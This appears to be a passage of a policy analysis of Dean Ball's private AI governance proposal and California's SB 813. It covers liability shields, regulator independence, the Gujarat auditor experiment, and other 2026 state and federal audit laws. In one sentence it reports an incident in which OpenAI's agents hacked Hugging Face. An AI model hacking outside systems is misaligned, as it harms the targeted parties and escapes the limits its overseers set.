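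Ball does not say whether the shield would still cover harm that predates a revocation, and either answer could weaken the deterrent further. If it did, B might lose protection against future claims but keep it for the disaster that led to the revocation of C's license. If it did not, A could face old claims that it thought the shield covered, and the commission would have even more reason to hesitate before revoking a license. A statute could avoid both results by reopening past claims only against the developer whose failure led to the revocation.

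Reputation might help keep developers careful. Ball argues that a certificate could matter more to developers than a fine, because they want to sell to banks and other heavily regulated customers. But this would work only if those customers could tell a strict regulator from a lax one.

The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies can hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. A regulator with two clients would lose half its business if one left, so it would have a strong reason to be accommodating. If a regulator had only one client, group punishment could not work because there would be no other clients to share the penalty.

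*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game theory model to examine the regulators' incentives. A regulator first decides whether to pay for good tests. Companies see its choice and then decide how careful to be. Good tests may cost the regulator more than it can recover from companies, so without government intervention regulators choose poor ones.

A flat government payment to regulators does not help if officials can't tell good regulators from bad ones, because both collect it. A bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches also works poorly, because companies act safely when they face a good regulator, which then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

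Ball's threat to revoke licenses resembles this recommendation, with a regulator's future income in place of the government payment. But the model assumes compulsory oversight and requires a government that can discover what regulators missed.

A commentator who had questioned Ball about the paper proposed several changes. Private regulators would post capital that they could lose, since losing money already paid in hurts more than losing possible future income. That capital could also compensate victims, since Ball's proposal includes no fund for them. Developers would carry insurance and lose their shield from tort suits above a ceiling of perhaps $50 million to $70 million, much lower than the $500 million Ball gives as an example. The private regulators would have to publish their methods and results.

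Publication is the easiest of these to defend, because Company A can avoid a regulator that is going easy on Company B only if it can see how that regulator treats B. Insurers would have a financial reason to check the audits, but they might struggle to price risks with so little history.

### When companies choose their own overseers

Credit rating agencies are a cautionary example because they gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that government did not formally oversee them. Ball's commission would oversee private regulators, but he does not say whether victims could sue a regulator that had been careless.

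There is some evidence that payment affected the ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Ball prefers a different comparison, the Alternative Investment Market, which is the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. He named it when the commentator asked him for a working market of regulators. To list there, a company must hire a "nominated adviser", a private firm that confirms the company meets the rules, keeps monitoring it and reports breaches to the exchange. This is a closer match to his proposal than his earlier example, FINRA, which oversees American brokers but has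 almost no competition.

The London market shows that overseers can compete for clients under a supervisor, but it does not prove that they are strict. It also has a tougher rule than any in Ball's paper. The exchange suspends trading in a company that loses its adviser and removes the company from the market if it can't find another within a month. Under Ball's proposal, a developer in the same position would lose only its shield from tort suits and could continue to sell its models.

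The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Some reports sold for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors were probably making up numbers.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. They randomly selected half the plants for a new system that changed four things:

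- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

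Gujarat already had a rule much like Ball's group punishment. If the state found an auditor's report inaccurate, it could revoke the auditor's certification and void its reports for other plants. Auditors filed false reports for years despite this rule, and officials barely reviewed the audits they received. This is a serious problem for Ball's proposal because it suggests that a severe penalty does little if government rarely looks for violations.

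The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and AI safety is harder to measure than smoke or wastewater. Still, at least two of the changes would fit Ball's scheme. The commission could repeat a random sample of a private regulator's tests, and developers could pay into a common fund. Random assignment would be harder to fit in, because Ball wants developers to choose their regulator. A compromise might let developers choose whose standards to follow but not who checks their compliance.

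Ball's suggestions for keeping regulators independent, such as making staff sell their AI shares, address the finances of individual employees but not a regulator's need to keep its clients. He says philanthropists could fund private regulators, which would reduce that need, but he does not require such funding.

### AI evaluators in 2026

The outside evaluators who already work with AI developers face milder versions of these problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stan reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. An evaluator that needs such credits depends on the company it is investigating, although this does not prove bias. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

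In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

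Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

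A license would fix part of the last problem, because Ball's private regulators could revoke a developer's shield from tort suits, while METR has nothing comparable to take away. But developers could still leave for another regulator. The social ties would be hard to avoid under any system, since many people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there.

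### Leicht's objections

Even strict private regulators can restrain only the developers that join. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher who likes much of Ball's approach, raises this problem in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. Leicht imagines a company that believes it is about to release a model that will change the world. The company might expect to become so rich and powerful that lawsuits no longer matter, and so have no reason to want a shield. A private regulator could only withhold a certificate from such a company, while a government could order it to stop.

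This objection applies equally to ordinary tort law, which also relies on the fear of having to pay. It is still strong, because the companies most confident in their models' power may be building the most dangerous ones. Ball's partial answer is to encourage developers to give the government early access to models for national security tests, but he gives nobody the power to block a release.

Leicht's second worry is national security. Government might exempt the most sensitive models from private oversight to protect secrets or speed up development, leaving ordinary developers with stricter rules than favored ones. Or it might require private regulators to meet expensive security standards, which would keep new ones out of the market. Leicht prefers the second option. Ball's paper does not discuss either possibility.

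Leicht also argues that the scheme depends on bad liability law. Developers join because they fear lawsuits, so fewer would join if legislators made liability fairer and more predictable. By Leicht's account, Ball replied in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht accepts the sentiment but points out that the scheme leaves that liability in place for everyone outside it.

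Ball has a better reply in the paper, where he describes the scheme as a market test in which developers choose between private oversight and ordinary liability. But the test would be lopsided, because a developer might choose private oversight only for the immunity, even if ordinary liability protected the public better. Ball's later draft of a federal bill would guide judges without creating a shield, which makes it closer to the kind of reform Leicht feared the scheme would discourage.

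Finally, Leicht thinks government might lose its own expertise. If private regulators handled the everyday work, legislators would have less reason to fund public experts, and government would lack them in an emergency. Leicht later argued in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that private governance should proceed only if government builds up its own capacity at the same time. Hadfield and Clark likewise say that government would need more technical experts to supervise private regulators.

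Ball has also discussed his plan with Brundage, another critic, but their published exchange, *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, reached no conclusion. Ball's paper partly answers Leicht's concern about government expertise, since it reserves seats on the commission for officials who know the technology. But a few expert commissioners could not audit several private regulators without a technical staff, and Ball's own example of the Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that Congress might not pay for one.

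## What California's SB 813 took from the idea and what it dropped

Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball held a fellowship, sponsored SB 813, which in California means that it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, carried the bill and announced it on March 26, 2025.

Fathom hoped to work under the law it was proposing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), reports that Fathom estimated only a handful of organizations could qualify as private regulators and counted itself among them. The page with Fathom's open letter to legislators, *The Merits of SB 813*, says the group is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate money. Fathom probably wasn't seeking profit, but it stood to gain a good deal of influence.

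Ball wrote in his spring essay in Hyperdimensional that his proposal drew on his work for Fathom, and that Fathom might pursue state policy on the subject. But he said he had taken no part in political efforts on any legislation, including drafting bills.

Ball praised SB 813 in the press release that launched it, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The release quotes him calling it "a first-of-its-kind bill" that could help government keep up with AI. Much of the quotation also appears in his essay. The release identifies him as a research fellow at George Mason University and does not mention his Fathom fellowship.

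### The version of March 2025

The first version of SB 813 called private regulators "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs. The attorney general would designate at least one, for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing AI developers and for handling dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not change it, which is close to the narrow role Ball wanted for his commission.

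Certification gave a defendant an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even when the plaintiff has proved everything else. If an AI system injured someone or damaged property, the defendant only had to show that an MRO had certified the system at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

This was much broader than the shield in Ball's paper, in four ways:

- It protected anyone sued over a certified system, including "deployers", the companies that put AI systems to use. Ball would protect only the certified developer.
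- It covered every kind of AI application, while Ball wrote about frontier AI.
- It applied whether or not anyone had misused the system.
- It protected reckless and grossly negligent defendants, whom Ball would leave open to suit.

The bill was closer to the wider shield in Ball's spring essay, but even that did not protect reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers.

The bill also settled whether a developer that loses its certificate can be sued for harm already done, which Ball had left open. Under SB 813, the defense depended on whether the product was certified when the injury occurred. A developer that lost its certificate in April could still use the defense against people its certified product had hurt in March.

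### The case against immunity

The California Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill on April 29. Its staff imagined a developer that gets an application for self-driving cars certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

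That objection is strong against the bill but weaker against Ball's paper. His shield would not cover the fleet company. The family could probably sue the developer too, unless the developer persuaded a court that ignoring the safety problems counted as misuse by its customer.

The staff also considered a certified companion chatbot that encourages its users to kill themselves. The users' families could not have sued, even though another pending bill would have given them the right to. Ball's paper leaves the outcome of such cases uncertain, as the Raine family's suit shows, but the first version of SB 813 would have blocked any claim short of intentional misconduct.

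The analysis also argues that immunity would leave a certified developer little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than its MRO required. Deployers would have a reason not to look at all, since it would be hard to show that a company intended the harm if it had never examined the product. This somewhat overstates the case against developers, because an MRO could withdraw the certificate of one that grew careless, though the developer would then lose immunity only for future injuries.

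The staff also warned of a race to the bottom among MROs, which the attorney general would have had few ways to detect. An MRO would have had to reapply every three years, but in between, the attorney general would have relied on what the MRO reported about itself in an annual report and an audit of its own independence. The worst penalty an MRO could have faced was losing its designation.

The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill on narrower grounds. The group pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed good safety standards, so it would not need a new law to benefit from complying with good MRO standards. It also argued that people who are hurt should not lose their claims because an MRO wrote poor standards.

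Three other groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if its MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate. The groups wanted legislators to drop the shield and require oversight, as they do for other products that can cause great harm.

Industry associations opposed the bill too, although it offered their members near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce said the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve MROs, and that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet, which represents technology companies, preferred standards from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both complained that MROs would exclude industry.

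Ball had expected the industry to welcome such a trade. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article excerpted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, he calls a federal standard shielding developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. The associations' opposition is some evidence that immunity is less attractive than he thought, but it isn't decisive, because they represent many companies that will never build a frontier model and have less to fear from lawsuits.

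Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced an open letter supporting the bill, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Academic supporters told the committee that ordinary agencies would struggle to regulate AI because nobody could forecast what it would be able to do or when. They thought independent experts could write strong standards and revise them quickly while answering to government.

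Gillian Hadfield, whose work Ball had built on, also praised the bill. But like Ball's proposal, it left out her requirements that oversight be compulsory and that government set the outcomes.

### From immunity to a presumption, and then to nothing

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care. Deployers lost their protection altogether. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0.

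The presumption was very weak. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This added almost nothing to what a negligence plaintiff must do anyway. Under the bill, the family in the self-driving example could have sued the fleet company as usual, and the developer as soon as they had some evidence against it.

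The same round of amendments clarified that MROs would certify particular models and applications, not companies. Later that year, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for certifying companies instead.

The bill next went to the Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state. Its staff could not estimate the cost to the attorney general's office but thought it might be significant. They estimated that an eight-hour court day cost about $10,500 and suggested that the presumption might encourage people to sue. That suggestion is odd because the presumption favored defendants, though arguments over certificates might well have lengthened trials. The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, and it went no further that year.

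Fathom continued to argue that ordinary tort law suited AI badly. In a newsletter post that autumn, it sympathized with a juror who has to decide whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. It wanted experts to define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition current. But it also said that plaintiffs needed a chance to have their claims heard in court, which Fathom's first bill would have denied many of them.

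McNerney rewrote SB 813 in January 2026. A new state commission, rather than the attorney general, would designate the private regulators, now called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). IVOs would still certify AI models and applications, but the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) include no protection from lawsuits. TechNet still opposed the bill, now complaining that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27.

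In June McNerney moved the job of setting standards from the private regulators to the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard for testing whether an AI system complied with California law and an advanced standard for testing whether it went well beyond the law. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard.

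Outside experts could submit standards, but the commission would decide which to adopt. This gave up the experiment Ball cared about most, in which private regulators compete by trying different standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Ball might have raised a similar objection, given his doubts about a single agency.

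On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards. The next day, the Business Software Alliance welcomed those cuts but still opposed the bill in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent on behalf of companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. The alliance thought it was too early for a state to pick approved auditors, especially since the bill did not require them to have done an AI audit before.

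The Assembly passed the final version on August 30 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and the Senate accepted it the same day with no votes against. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

OpenAI endorsed the bill that day, two weeks after its trade association had opposed it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California could help set the rules in the meantime. He said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it had not endorsed before. Ball had joined the company in July, but the endorsement doesn't show what he thinks of the law, because he wrote in Hyperdimensional when he announced the job that he could publicly disagree with OpenAI's positions.

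### What the law does

The law shields nobody from lawsuits. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets developers operate in California without hiring an IVO. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. But the Government Operations Agency, which will designate IVOs, has until January 1, 2028 to write the requirements for becoming one, so the first IVOs may not start work until then.

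An IVO is an auditor that the agency has recognized as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. It can assess a system for whoever hires it, but the law creates no certificate for it to issue and gives it no power over developers. Each year it must report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that could affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

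Developers can choose and pay their own IVO at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct financial pressure to pass a client, but an IVO that depends on repeat business could still be lenient, as auditors were in Gujarat.

One sentence about lawsuits remains in SB 813. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can cite its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The consumer lawyers said the law already worked roughly this way.

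The sentence could also work against developers. The Business Software Alliance worried that companies would feel pressured to buy audits as a defense, and asked for a rule that not having one could not be used to prove negligence. The final text omits that rule and provides only that failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own. A plaintiff might still argue that a careful developer would have had an audit.

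The alliance also pointed out that nobody could tell which standards would count as "identified". Earlier versions of the bill would have had a commission publish them. The signed law has working groups of AI engineers and safety experts to help identify standards, but no formal procedure for adopting one, so courts may have to decide which standards count.

| | Ball's paper (April 2025) | First version of SB 813 (March 2025) | SB 813 as signed (September 2026) |
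|---|---|---|---|
| **Who licenses private regulators** | A government commission | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| **What they certify** | The developer as a whole | AI models and applications, though the text was unclear about developers | Nothing; they assess systems for clients |
| **Protection from lawsuits** | A bar on tort suits against the developer over misuse | A defense to any claim of injury or property damage, for anyone sued | None; an audit counts as relevant evidence |
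| **Conduct left unprotected** | Recklessness, deceit and gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | Not applicable |

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, alongside it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits.

### Other laws of 2026, and Ball's later view

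Illinois simply required audits through SB 315, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 1, 2028, they must hire independent auditors to check that they comply with the law and must publish summaries of the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and companies that accept audits as a legal duty do not need a liability shield to persuade them.

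Connecticut came closest to Ball's bargain. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certification would help a company in court without giving it complete immunity. Virginia has told a state commission to study how to license such organizations.

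In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July and would require the largest frontier developers to hire federally licensed IVOs. Under the June draft, IVOs would verify twice a year that a developer was following the law and would also judge whether its safety plan was adequate. A federal center could suspend a careless IVO or refer a developer to the attorney general.

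LawAI objects that under most of these schemes developers would choose and pay the organizations that judge them. It proposes that government require liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which Ball published after accepting the OpenAI job but before starting it, he called the June draft "a giant leap" for Congress and very close to what he wanted. He still favored several licensed private auditors, perhaps one each for cyber risks, biological risks and AI systems that speed up AI research. He argued that private auditors could pay technical experts more than government does, and that other countries might trust them more than an American agency.

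But the liability shield, which was central to Ball's 2025 proposal, was now only one option. Government could offer certified companies a safe harbor, buy models only from them, or require certification for the largest developers. He added that big customers and insurers would probably avoid uncertified developers anyway, so the threat of losing a certificate could be powerful without any change to tort law.

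Ball had also changed his mind about standards, which his paper had private regulators write from the start. He now wanted auditors to begin by checking whether a developer followed its own published safety plan, and he was neutral on whether private bodies or a government agency should eventually write the rules. He accepted as "legitimate" the criticism that auditors would then be holding developers to promises the developers had written themselves. He answered that nobody yet knew how to write excellent safety standards, that the leading developers were currently best placed to write good ones, and that there was not much time.
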